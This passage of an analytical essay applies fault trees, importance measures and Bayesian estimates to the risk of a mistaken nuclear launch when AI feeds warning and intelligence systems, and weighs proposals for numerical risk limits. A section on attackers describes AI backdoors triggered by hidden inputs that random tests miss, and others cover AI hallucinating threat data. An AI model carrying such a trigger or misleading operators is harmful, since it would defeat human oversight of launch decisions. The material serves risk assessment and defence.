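The gate matters more for a warning system that can cause trouble by speaking or by staying silent. Take the original satellite software from the previous example, but suppose that commanders treat its silence as an attack only half the time, and leave out the radars for simplicity. With O for silence, T for commanders treating silence as an attack, and F for a false indication if the software is running:

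Launch = (O·T + NOT O·F)·H·L

The combinations that cause the top event are now called prime implicants, because they can require that something has not failed. Here they are O-T-H-L, NOT O-F-H-L and T-F-H-L. The last one leaves out whether the software is silent, because if T and F are both true along with H and L, a launch follows either way.

Andrews and Beeson split Birnbaum importance into two parts. Failure criticality is the probability that everything else is in a state where the component's failure would cause the top event. Repair criticality is the probability that its return to working order would. With the invented inputs, where H × L is 0.02:

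Failure criticality of O = T × (1 − F) × H × L = 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0099

Repair criticality of O = F × (1 − T) × H × L = 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.0001

Their extended measure is the sum of the two parts, 0.0100. The ordinary formula, Q₁ − Q₀, gives the difference, 0.0098. The error is small here, but if commanders treated silence as an attack only 1% of the time, the two parts would be equal and ordinary Birnbaum importance would be zero. Yet in about one crisis in 2,500, whether the software was running would still determine whether a launch happened.

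*Importance Measures for Non-Coherent-System Analysis* (Beeson and Andrews, 2003) splits Fussell-Vesely importance in the same way. In this example, the value is 0.51 for silence and 0.49 for running, so roughly half of the mistaken launches would involve software that had gone silent, and the other half software that was running but gave a false indication. Ensuring that the software never went silent would only halve the risk.

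The split also affects when to make repairs. Andrews and Beeson advise against repairing a component while its return to service could cause the top event. Restarting warning software during a crisis, for example, could supply the last false indication needed to cause that event. Staff could reduce this danger by checking the software's first outputs against the raw sensor data before commanders see them.

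## Estimating the probabilities and testing the rankings

Every probability in the worked example is invented, and even the 2013 model of mistaken launch relies on NORAD alarm counts that are more than forty years old. No leader has ever launched on a false warning, so analysts cannot calculate the probability of such a launch from how often it has happened. They can still rule out some values, and some conclusions from the tree hold for all the remaining ones.

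### Learning from events that never happened

Suppose an event could have happened on n occasions and never did. Barrett and colleagues first treat every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then use Bayes' rule to update that assumption. If the event has probability p, the chance of n occasions without it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the record favours low values of p. The updated distribution, or posterior, is:

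f(p) = (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ

Its average is 1/(n + 2), which is one half with no relevant cases and one third with one case. The model uses these two averages for a leader's launch order. If officers in one country had handled two serious alarms a year for 37 years and promoted none, n would be 74 and the average chance of promotion would be 1.3%.

When n is small, the answer depends heavily on the starting assumption. Statisticians often use an alternative, the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to probabilities near 0 and 1. It would lower the one-case average from 33% to 25%, and the average yearly probability after 37 years without a mistaken launch from 2.6% to 1.3%.

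A second method asks which probabilities would make the quiet record surprising. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper limit:

Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, the limit is 8% a year. Extending the record to 2026 lowers it only to about 6%.

This calculation treats all years as alike, although much of the risk probably comes from crises. On a strict count, the only relevant US-Russian crisis was over Cuba, before the present warning systems existed. One crisis without a mistaken launch rules out only launch probabilities above 95% per crisis. Confirming that the risk is as low as the worked example's 0.000022 would take about 135,000 crises.

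Hellman also recommends learning from partial failures. His example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal accidents until July 2000, when a tyre burst, ruptured a fuel tank and started a fire, and the aircraft crashed. Concorde's tyres had been failing 10 to 100 times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than 10% of the failures had pierced a tank. An analyst could have estimated the probabilities of the first two steps from Concorde's record and those of the last two from other aircraft.

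Near misses and war games could play the same role for nuclear war, but estimates based on them depend more on judgement. During the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly ordered his crew to arm a nuclear torpedo before another officer talked him out of it. Hellman thinks around 25% is a reasonable probability that the crew would have used it, because one of the two officers wanted to, but another analyst could defend a very different number.

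Experts can estimate probabilities where records are inadequate, but their answers depend partly on how a survey asks the question. Barrett and colleagues suspect that Senator Lugar's survey overstated how likely respondents thought nuclear terrorism was. The survey offered answers from 0 to 100%, which could have drawn people towards the higher figures.

### How many tests would be enough

The same arithmetic gives the number of failure-free tests needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a system's failure probability is below a given value:

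| Failure probability to rule out | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 or higher | About 30 |
| 1 in 1,000 or higher | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10 million or higher | About 30 million |

The last row matches a limit that some have proposed for launch risk. A single failure would raise the number of tests needed to about 47 million, and if engineers changed the system to fix the fault, they would have to start the tests over.

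Running 30 million simulated tests at one per second would take just under a year. A bigger obstacle is making the tests represent real use and keeping them independent of one another. If engineers made 30 million small variations on 1,000 recorded events, the tests might provide little more evidence than 1,000 independent ones, which would only support a limit of 0.3%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how to calculate cautious limits that allow for doubts about independence.

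An AND gate can avoid the need for so many tests only if engineers have good evidence, other than from testing the barriers together, that they fail independently. Three independent barriers that each fail once in 200 attempts would all fail together about once in 8 million, and testing each barrier would take only 600 trials. Without that evidence, engineers would have to test the barriers together, and ruling out a shared cause that defeats all three as often as once in 10 million would take 30 million tests.

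### Why AI is harder to test

A fixed AI model consistently gives the wrong answer on certain inputs, so its errors are not random the way a worn-out pump's failures are. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a safety consultancy's report for the UK nuclear regulator, considers it more practical to treat the errors as random anyway, because nobody can list all those inputs. The failure probability then depends on both the model and the mix of inputs it receives.

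Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is wrong on 0.1% of ordinary inputs and 20% of unusual ones. If 1% of inputs are unusual in calm times, its overall error rate is 0.3%. If 40% are unusual in a crisis, the rate is 8%. Tests on data from calm times would miss this 27-fold increase, no matter how many were run.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes designing tests around a statistical model of the conditions an AI system will meet. In its railway example, analysts estimate how many people will be on the tracks over a given number of operating hours, and the safety requirements state what percentage of them the system must recognise. Railway operators can observe how often people walk on tracks, but nobody knows how often jamming, unusual exercises or real attacks would occur in a future nuclear crisis.

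Real attacks are also missing from the training data, so developers would have to simulate them. Adelard warns that even detailed simulations simplify reality and that small changes in data can affect a model in ways that are hard to predict. It suggests that developers may need to include extra examples of rare, dangerous events. But a missile-warning model trained on many simulated attacks might overestimate the likelihood of an attack and raise more false alarms.

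Updates are also a problem. When engineers change ordinary software, they can often retest only the affected parts. Retraining an AI model can change its behaviour on every input, and even the order of the training data can matter. Adelard therefore expects almost any change to the training process to require complete revalidation. Engineers could rerun automated tests on each new version, but a model that the military retrained every year would never have more than one year of operating experience.

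Operators also cannot rely on the AI to report its own chance of error. Adelard finds little evidence that models' confidence scores match the probability that an answer is correct, and advises against relying on them during operation. The Defense Innovation Unit has requested threat-analysis software that provides such scores. Operators could not take a score of 90% to mean a 10% chance of error unless someone had checked how often answers with that score were correct under similar conditions.

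### An attacker has no failure rate

Tests with randomly chosen inputs are almost useless against a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger would appear by chance in one input in a trillion, 30 million random tests would have a 0.003% chance of finding it. An attacker who knows the trigger can wait for a crisis and supply it on the first attempt. Adelard notes that models built on other developers' pre-trained models may contain accidental or malicious backdoors.

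An analyst can split the probability of successful manipulation into two parts:

Probability of manipulation = probability that someone tries × probability that the attempt succeeds

Tests can provide some evidence about the second part. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* recommends simulated attacks on the AI and its operators, and trials with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. But simulated attacks can use only known methods, and the success rate would change if attackers found a better one. The first part depends on the choices of an adversary, who might try harder as commanders came to rely more on the AI, so even an accurate past frequency could be a poor guide.

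It is more useful to assume that the attack succeeds and recalculate the tree. In the worked example, an attacker who caused a false AI intelligence report would raise the launch probability to about 1 in 4,550 per crisis. An attacker who controlled one AI model behind both the intelligence and the satellite data would raise it to 1 in 50. These figures are invented and don't measure how likely either attack is, but they are a reason to protect a shared model first.

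### What reliability engineers do without good data

Engineers still cannot calculate routine failure rates for much of the digital equipment in nuclear power plants, although plants have reported digital failures for decades. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) found 43 digital failures among 1,580 safety reports from US plants between 2016 and 2023. Twenty involved software. The study also found 636 possible digital failures in a broader industry database covering 1997 to 2023. The records did not consistently show how many devices were in use, how long they had run or how often plants had called on them, so they lacked the denominators needed to calculate failure rates. The cause was unknown in 61% of the software cases.

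Liu and colleagues recommend modelling explicitly which plant functions each digital failure would disable. For failures that affect several functions, they suggest using extreme values to see how much the result could change. An analyst can do both for AI in a launch tree without knowing the AI's error rate.

Another approach estimates software failures from how developers wrote and checked the program. *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a method based on how likely people are to introduce defects during each development task and how likely reviews are to remove them. This method suits software that people write line by line, but it is less informative about a learned model, whose behaviour comes mostly from its training data.

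For machine-learning control systems, Shorthill and colleagues use a different method that compares new inputs with the training data and looks for drift, a gradual change in the inputs. They demonstrate it on a control system for an experimental reactor. A similar method could alert missile-warning staff when the AI's inputs were unlike its training data, but it could not show whether a particular answer was wrong.

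Simulation can replace missing failure records when engineers understand the physics. Bui, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Generation Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, simulated 40 years of metal fatigue and maintenance in one part of a pair of emergency diesel generators. They estimated the fraction of failures that would affect both generators at 0.0023, compared with an industry estimate of 0.0138. But that part accounted for only one of 52 recorded generator failures, so combining the two estimates lowered the overall figure by 1.6%. Engineers have no equivalent of the laws of metal fatigue for predicting when an AI model will misread a warning.

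Some researchers doubt that component failure rates are the right starting point for AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) argues that an AI system can find routes to failure that its designers did not anticipate. This concern applies more to AI agents that plan their own actions than to software that only classifies infrared signals. A precise failure rate for an agent could be misleading if the fault tree omitted the most dangerous thing the agent might do. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a framework that rates AI risks in broad bands, with documented assumptions, rather than assigning exact probabilities.

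Adelard concludes that nobody can currently show AI components to be as reliable as conventional technology. It recommends designing the wider system to tolerate AI failures, or to detect them and recover. Minimal cut sets help because they show which other barriers would have to fail along with the AI to cause the top event, even if the AI's error rate is unknown.

### Which conclusions survive a wrong guess

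The least certain input in the worked example is A, the probability that AI-assisted intelligence falsely reports an imminent attack. The next table varies A over a 500-fold range and keeps the other invented inputs fixed. Its last column shows the factor by which the risk would increase if the AI could raise the alarm without a second source.

| A | Launches per million crises | Birnbaum importance | Fussell-Vesely importance | Risk achievement worth | Increase if AI alone can raise the alarm |
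|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.42 | 0.00022 | 0.52 | 520 | 48 times |
| 0.01 | 2.4 | 0.00022 | 0.92 | 92 | 84 times |
| 0.1 | 22 | 0.00022 | 0.99 | 9.9 | 90 times |
| 0.5 | 110 | 0.00022 | 0.998 | 2.0 | 91 times |

The launch probability changes about 260-fold, so the total is almost useless as a prediction. Risk achievement worth changes just as much, because it is a fixed numerator divided by that total. The AI's Birnbaum importance does not depend on A, but its rank does. The AI ranks last of the three sources when A is 0.1 and ties with the radars for first when A is 0.001.

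The AI has opposite ranks by Fussell-Vesely importance and risk achievement worth as long as it is wrong more often than either sensor. An analyst could therefore be confident of these ranks without knowing any of the three error rates accurately.

The case for requiring a second source is even stronger, because letting the AI raise the alarm alone multiplies the risk by at least 48 at every value in the table. The value of the human steps does not depend on A, but it does depend on H and L, which are also invented, and on the assumption that people judge AI reports as well as they judge other evidence.

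Whether AI makes the whole system safer is much less certain. With the numbers from the earlier comparison of the same tree with and without AI, AI lowers the risk only if A is below about 10.4%. This threshold is far easier to test than one in ten million, since 28 representative exercises without a false report would be enough to support it. However, a system with a true error rate of 5%, well below the threshold, would still give at least one false report in 28 exercises about three times in four, so a fairer trial would use more exercises and allow a few errors. The exercises would also have to test whether staff still resolved alarms quickly when the AI caused the mistake.

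### Which unknowns matter most

Varying one input at a time can miss dangerous combinations. Monte Carlo simulation varies all the inputs together. It draws a value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the launch probability, and repeats this thousands of times. Barrett and colleagues used a version called Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input's range into equally probable slices and draws from every slice, so that the samples don't miss part of the range by chance.

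A single best guess can understate the average risk. Suppose A could be anywhere from 0.01 to 1, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The median is 0.1, but the high values pull the average up to about 0.21. Since the launch probability rises linearly with A, the average risk is about twice what a best guess of 0.1 would give.

Uncertainty importance measures how much of the uncertainty in the result comes from uncertainty in each input. Barrett and colleagues ranked the simulated values of each input and of the result, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They ignored the sign, so a value near 1 means that the result nearly always rises, or nearly always falls, as the input rises, while a value near 0 means that there is no such pattern.

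Four groups of inputs stood out:

- the decision time for low-level alarms
- the number of serious alarms a year
- whether the apparent attack comes from land-based or submarine missiles
- the chance that leaders launch on a false alarm

Their relative importance varied with the level of tension and with whether leaders might launch in calm times. The rate of nuclear terrorism was also very uncertain, but it mattered little, probably because the other causes of false alarms were much more common.

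An input can have low uncertainty importance and still be worth changing. The time staff take to resolve an alarm is not among the four groups because its average varies only from 1 to 6 minutes in the model, while decision time varies from zero to more than 20 minutes. But the chance that an alarm stays unresolved depends equally on both times. AI that resolved alarms faster could therefore reduce the risk considerably, even though knowing the present resolution time more precisely would do little to narrow the estimate.

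The worked example shows the same distinction. Its most likely cut set is S-A-H-L. Suppose the ranges for A and L each span a factor of 100, and those for S and H a factor of 10 (these ranges are also invented). If S-A-H-L were the only cut set, A and L would each contribute 40% of the variance in the logarithm of the result, and S and H 10% each. H and L both have a Fussell-Vesely importance of 1, but better data on L would be more informative because less is known about it.

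Barrett and colleagues' ranking likewise depends on the ranges they chose, and it cannot reveal errors in the tree's structure. If Podvig is right that Russia would normally wait for nuclear explosions before launching, sampling from a tree that lacks this condition would not reveal the omission. Barrett and colleagues think some of their inputs are probably too high and that missing routes to war could make the total too low, so they advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and trends than to specific values.

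Militaries could narrow some of these uncertainties with information they already hold, such as recent alarm counts and realistic decision times. They could estimate A by testing the AI in exercises. The probability of a launch decision will remain the hardest to estimate, because a leader in an exercise knows that no missiles will fly. Hellman wants governments to declassify more results from war games, which would at least show how often players choose to launch.

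## Numerical limits on launch risk and the objections to them

An analyst who cannot predict the probability of a mistaken launch might still be able to judge whether it is above some maximum. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose that governments agree on a maximum. Three weeks before the paper was published, Presidents Biden and Xi promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but Saltini and Pan consider that promise inadequate.

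Saltini and Pan start from the general goal that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use. Governments would turn this into a measurable objective, such as keeping the risk of an accidental launch (which for Saltini and Pan includes a mistaken one) below 1 in 10 million a year. Each state would then use probabilistic risk assessment, the family of methods that includes fault trees, to check whether its own mix of AI and other systems met the limit.

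### A hallucinated threat

Saltini and Pan illustrate the method with an event tree, which starts from an initial failure and works forward through the barriers that could stop it. In their example, an AI system hallucinates threat data. Redundant systems might correct the data automatically. If they do not, operators might check the source data from the early-warning system. If both barriers fail, the false data travel onward and become the basis for strike recommendations. Saltini and Pan give no probabilities, so the ones below are invented:

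```
AI hallucinates threat data                        1 a year
├─ Redundant systems correct the data              (stops here)
└─ Redundant systems miss the error                0.01
   ├─ Operators find the error in the source data  (stops here)
   └─ Operators miss the error                     0.05
      └─ Leaders receive strike recommendations    0.0005 a year
```

Leaders would receive false recommendations about once in 2,000 years. To stay within the limit, they could act on no more than one in 5,000 of them. The fraction would have to be even lower in practice, because the limit applies to the combined risk from all initial failures, and this is only one of them. If the combined risk exceeds the limit, the state has to remove some of its riskier uses of AI or strengthen the barriers.

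Without the redundant systems, false recommendations would reach leaders every 20 years, even with a human in the loop each time. This is why Saltini and Pan think that requiring a human in the loop guarantees nothing. The requirement prescribes a feature of the system but not the result. They borrow a comparison that the NRC, the US reactor regulator, uses to explain its approach. A skydiving rule could require the parachute to open above 5,000 feet without specifying whether a rip-cord or an automatic device opens it. A rule that requires human control is more like one that requires a rip-cord.

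The phrase is also vague. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), finds little clarity about what states mean by "human-in-the-loop" or "meaningful human control".

The proposed limit is far below published estimates of the risk. The 2013 model by Barrett and colleagues gives a median risk of 0.9% a year, which is 90,000 times the limit. Even the bottom of their lowest interval, 0.001%, is 100 times the limit. If these estimates are even roughly right, the warning systems of the United States and Russia would exceed the limit even without AI.

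The general goal and the limit can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same AI system. A system that halved a risk of 0.9% would meet the goal but leave the state far above the limit. If the risk were 1 in 100 million a year, AI could make it nine times as high without exceeding the limit. A government would need to decide which one it was promising to meet.

### Precedents from reactors and warheads

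Reactor regulators once relied mainly on prescriptive rules, which required redundant safety features against the accidents they foresaw without considering how likely each was. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 changed this by using event trees and fault trees to estimate the risks of accidents and radioactive releases. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC expanded its research into these methods.

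Saltini and Pan's main precedent is a 1986 benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. Its history is less encouraging than they suggest. According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff paper (1998), the 1986 policy only proposed the figure for further study. Staff concluded in 1993 that such a guideline would be stricter than the safety goals it was meant to support, and regulators turned to other measures.

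Those goals at least have a clear basis for comparison. The NRC wrote that a plant should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and that its risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of competing ways to generate electricity. Nuclear deterrence has no equally obvious competitor to set a limit against. Even the reactor precedent is unsettled, since US law now requires regulation to be "efficient". The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear power's new rule book* (2026) asks whether probabilistic methods will remain applicable under the new regime.

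The United States also has numerical limits for its warheads. Weaver recounts in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that an early Pentagon study assumed the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. The study recommended a maximum probability of 1 in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 a year for atomic bombs. By the late 1960s, it was often unclear whether a stated probability applied to one weapon or all of them, and to a year or a weapon's lifetime. A launch limit would also need to specify what it covers and over what period. If each of the nine nuclear states only just met a limit of 1 in 10 million a year, the world's risk would be about 1 in a million a year.

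In 1968 Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, settled the matter for warheads. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a handbook chapter, lists essentially the same criteria today:

| Situation, before the warhead receives its arming signals | Maximum probability of a nuclear detonation |
|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 1 in a billion per warhead lifetime |
| An accident, such as a crash or fire | 1 in a million per accident |

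Under a third criterion, if the warhead's high explosive starts to detonate at a single point, the chance that this produces a nuclear explosion must not exceed one in a million.

Engineers at Sandia Laboratories soon found that they could not measure such probabilities, because too few weapons had been in accidents. Instead, they studied how components behaved in fires and crashes, and were shocked to find that circuit boards melted and shorted to other parts and that impacts forced switches closed. They responded with a new design that isolates the parts needed for detonation, lets in only signals that an accident is very unlikely to produce, and makes some essential parts fail early in a fire.

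A modern warhead also has two independent "stronglinks", switches that block the arming signals until each receives its own unique pattern. If each failed in one accident in 1,000, both would fail in one in a million. Weaver reports that designers can now support claims at this level without underground nuclear tests. The designers' evidence comes largely from the physics of the components, and AI models have no counterpart to that physics.

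A closer precedent for launches is the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon System Safety Assessments* (1996), a chapter of a Pentagon manual. Under it, each weapon system or launch platform normally received an "inadvertent launch analysis", which was usually based on a fault tree or a probabilistic risk assessment but did not have to include numbers. The department's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) replaced that chapter and still requires measures to prevent inadvertent launch. But, as in Boeing's analysis of the 1960s, "inadvertent" does not cover a president who orders a launch after a false warning.

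### What importance measures would add

A government can use a limit to judge whether its system passes. Saltini and Pan say a government should change a system that fails, but they do not explain how to choose the change. Importance measures can help with that choice.

If a crisis like the one in the worked example happens once every 50 years, and no other route leads to a launch, a limit of 1 in 10 million a year allows five launches per million crises. The 50-year interval and the example's inputs are invented. In the earlier comparison, the system without AI meets the limit, with 4.6 launches per million crises. Using AI only to help staff resolve alarms also meets it, with 0.9, but using AI only for intelligence reports exceeds it, with 22.

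To pass, the failing system must cut its risk by a factor of 4.4. Risk reduction worth shows whether improving a single component could achieve this. The radars' value is only 1.1, so no improvement to them alone would be enough. The table shows how far each of the five inputs would have to fall for the system to pass if the others stayed the same.

| Input | Present value (invented) | Value that meets the limit |
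|---|---|---|
| A: false AI-assisted intelligence | 0.1 | 0.022 |
| S: false satellite indication | 0.01 | 0.0015 |
| R: false radar indication | 0.001 | None |
| H: staff do not resolve the alarm | 0.2 | 0.045 |
| L: leader orders a launch | 0.1 | 0.023 |

The minimal cut sets show that AI should not be able to raise the alarm alone. If it could, this system would produce about 2,000 launches per million crises, 400 times the allowance. To meet the allowance, the AI would have to give a false report in no more than about one crisis in 4,000, and supporting that claim would take some 12,000 failure-free exercises. With the two-source rule in place, the AI needs an error rate of no more than 0.022, which about 140 failure-free exercises could support.

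A similar restriction applies to an AI model that serves two warning sources. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, recommends that militaries using AI adopt nuclear command's principle of containment, which includes avoiding a single vulnerability shared across the force. An analyst can search a launch tree, without using probabilities, for any cut set in which every false indication could come from the same model.

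### Routes that set no number

The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal for a common framework to assess AI in nuclear systems. US Strategic Command, several Pentagon offices and the agency responsible for warheads would write the framework. Evaluators would measure how often a model generates false content, using data similar to the data it would process in use. They would apply stricter oversight to early warning than to lower-risk work such as modelling how warheads age. The proposal sets no pass mark, but its tests could supply some of the missing inputs for a fault tree, including A.

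The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit, promotes fail-safe reviews. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* describes these as periodic, comprehensive reviews of a state's nuclear weapon systems to find weaknesses and ways to prevent accidental or unauthorised use. According to NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review*, a US committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick conducted one in the early 1990s, and the government later adopted safeguards it had identified. Congress ordered another, which ended in 2024 and whose aims included preventing a launch on false warning.

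Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear state to conduct reviews that take AI into account. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), she warns that three assumptions behind earlier reviews may no longer hold: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test the technology adequately. A fault tree built on the same assumptions would have the same weaknesses.

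The Arms Control Association, a US advocacy group, considers a human in the loop necessary but insufficient and is trying to make human control more specific. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, proposes "firebreaks", automated safeguards that would block any step towards nuclear use without human approval. For example, states would physically disconnect early-warning AI from launch authority and would not use AI to select nuclear targets. The association is working with a research group at Berkeley and the European Leadership Network on what the network's *Firebreaks* describes as a menu of specific options. The association's November article, *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), calls for agreements that turn the political principle of human control into operational safeguards.

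In the launch tree, a physical disconnection would prevent an AI error from causing a launch by itself, but it would not stop the AI from misleading the people who remain. Kimball's proposal to move away from prompt retaliation could do more because it would give staff longer to resolve an alarm, and every minimal cut set in the worked example includes their failure to do so.

These routes include no threshold, so they would not settle whether a particular AI system is safe enough. Their advantage is that states could begin without agreeing on how to calculate a probability.

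### Events and interactions that nobody foresaw

Some objections to a limit undermine only the total probability, while others also undermine the ranking of components. The difference matters because a government could use the ranking without adopting a limit.

A fault tree contains only the failures that someone thought to include, which is an especially serious problem for nuclear command. Shanahan thinks no current model or simulation can capture the complexity of the whole enterprise during a real crisis, and he considers exercises and war games crucial but insufficient. Nobody can calculate the probability of routes to launch that haven't been imagined, and a limit of 1 in 10 million leaves very little room for them.

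A total that omits a route can still be useful. If the inputs are sound, the omission makes the total too low, so a system that exceeds the limit on known routes alone has certainly failed, while one that stays below it might exceed it once the missing route is counted.

The ranking can also stay the same if the missing route is unrelated to the listed components. Suppose such a route added 100 launches per million crises to the worked example's 22 (an invented figure). The AI's Fussell-Vesely importance would drop from 0.99 to 0.18, the satellites' from 0.91 to 0.17 and the radars' from 0.10 to 0.02. The original total would be far too low, but the order of the three sources would not change.

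Unforeseen interactions between the listed components are a more serious problem. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways operators cannot anticipate and are so tightly coupled that one failure spreads before anyone can intervene. Scott Sagan applied this theory to US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and argued that added safeguards can themselves create dangers.

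One of his cases is the B-52 that crashed near Thule, Greenland, in 1968 with four nuclear weapons aboard. The Air Force kept a bomber near the warning radar there so that its crew could report whether a loss of contact with the base meant an attack. If a weapon had exploded in the crash, the bomber could have caused the kind of false warning it was there to prevent, because the United States could have lost contact with both the base and the bomber, as it would in an attack.

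AI could create similar links. Shanahan warns of risks that emerge when complex systems, human judgement and organisations interact. In the worked example, suppose the intelligence AI also reads radar data without the analyst's knowledge, and a false radar indication always makes it report an attack. One radar error then supplies two of the three votes, so R-H-L becomes a minimal cut set and replaces the two longer sets that contain R.

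| Result (invented inputs) | Tree as drawn | With the hidden link |
|---|---|---|
| Launches per million crises | 22 | 40 |
| Fussell-Vesely importance of the AI's own errors | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Fussell-Vesely importance of the satellites | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Fussell-Vesely importance of the radars | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Risk achievement worth of the radars | 98 | 500 |

The total less than doubles, but the Fussell-Vesely ranking of the three sources disappears. Perrow and Sagan's objection can therefore undermine the ranking more than the total.

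Engineers can reply that they could find this link by tracing data flows and then add it to the fault tree. Perrow and Sagan could answer that there will always be another undiscovered link. Both sides have reason to favour looser coupling, such as separate data sources and more time to decide, because it limits the damage from links that nobody has found. Saltini and Pan likewise want to keep defence in depth, meaning layered safety systems that are very unlikely to fail together. They acknowledge that probabilistic methods are weak on human and organisational causes.

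### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, challenges the practice of explaining accidents as combinations of component failures. In her account, accidents result from inadequate control over how a system behaves, and they can happen while every part works as specified. The false alarm of 1995 fits this description, because the Russian radar correctly tracked a real rocket.

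Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The analyst first defines the losses to prevent, then maps who controls what and what feedback they receive. For each control action, the analyst asks how it could be unsafe and looks for circumstances that could make that happen. NORAD's report of high confidence in an attack is one such action:

| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
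|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | NORAD does not report a real attack |
| Someone takes it when it is harmful | NORAD reports an attack that is not happening |
| It comes at the wrong time | NORAD reports before the radars could have seen the missiles |
| It lasts too long | The report stands after the sensor indications have disappeared |

The last two have no events of their own in the worked example, so STPA could improve the tree. But adding events would not fully answer Leveson's objection. If danger comes from how working parts interact, a failure probability for each part measures the wrong thing, and neither the total nor the ranking has a sound basis.

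A basic event does not have to be a broken part, which partly answers the objection. "The AI fails to recognise a harmless rocket" can describe software that meets its specification. STPA also gives no probabilities, so it cannot show whether AI's benefits outweigh its harms or which of 50 unsafe actions to deal with first. An analyst could use STPA to find the events and a fault tree to compare those with some evidence behind them. Ranking the rest, even roughly, might suggest more knowledge than anyone has.

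### States that accept risk on purpose

A risk assessment takes a state's launch policy as given, but governments choose their policies partly to influence one another. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. If so, a government might want AI exactly where a safety analyst would forbid it. Kimball calls nuclear deterrence "a scheme for making war less probable by making nuclear war more probable". Saltini and Pan accept that a state that feels at a disadvantage may tolerate more risk from AI in return for faster decisions.

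The political setting strengthens this objection. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House research centre, finds that nuclear states are responding to growing dangers with deterrence rather than cooperation. New START, which capped US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

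However, a government that wants others to believe its threats gains nothing from a hidden software error. Torges expects commanders to welcome protection against hacking and malfunction because it preserves their control, but to resist checks on their own orders. Halving H and halving L reduce the risk equally in the worked example, but by Torges's reasoning, leaders would accept a better staff check more readily than a rule requiring a second person to approve a launch.

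Strategic choices mostly affect the total launch risk. If a government's brinkmanship caused a crisis every five years instead of every 50, the limit would allow only 0.5 launches per million crises instead of five. The three warning sources would keep their ranks unless the government also changed the rule for combining them, for example by letting AI raise the alarm alone.

### Secret data and small numbers

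A state that announced a launch risk of 1 in 10 million a year could not prove it to a rival. The inputs include alarm records, decision times and software, all of which militaries keep secret. A list of components with high risk achievement worth would also show an attacker what to target. Kimball notes that states can verify a freeze on missile launchers with their own intelligence, but software can change without outsiders being able to tell. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) includes the difficulty of verification among five principles for using AI in this field.

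Saltini and Pan think a shared safety goal is more practical than a ban on particular systems, partly because a ban on something as intangible as AI is hard to verify. But a rival would find a claimed probability at least as hard to check.

A limit could still be useful inside one country, as the warhead criteria are. The European Leadership Network's *Global nuclear fail-safe meeting summaries and related documents* likewise describes fail-safe reviews as steps that need no negotiation, treaty or verification. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, suggests independent audits and regular reports on AI in nuclear operations, which could reveal something about a state's methods without publishing its data.

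Secrecy does not make a state's own total or ranking wrong. It prevents outsiders from calculating the total, but they could work out parts of the ranking if they knew the decision rule and which warning source made the most errors.

Finally, a small number can reassure people who should be worried. Weaver quotes a military statement after a nuclear weapons accident that the chances of an explosion were "so remote that they can be ruled out completely". A 1961 bomber crash in North Carolina damaged or activated three of one bomb's four safety mechanisms, and a single switch prevented a detonation. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies: Failing the Grade* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2019) criticizes civil risk studies too.

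The chance that a fault tree is wrong can add far more risk than the tree itself calculates. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the tree is badly wrong and that the true risk in that case is 1 in 1,000 a year (both figures are invented). This possibility alone adds a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, which is 100 times the limit of 1 in 10 million. To claim a risk below the limit, the state would have to be more than 99.99% sure that its tree was not wrong in this way. This objection applies less to a ranking of components because a ranking does not imply that the whole system is safe, though a low rank can make a dangerous component look harmless.

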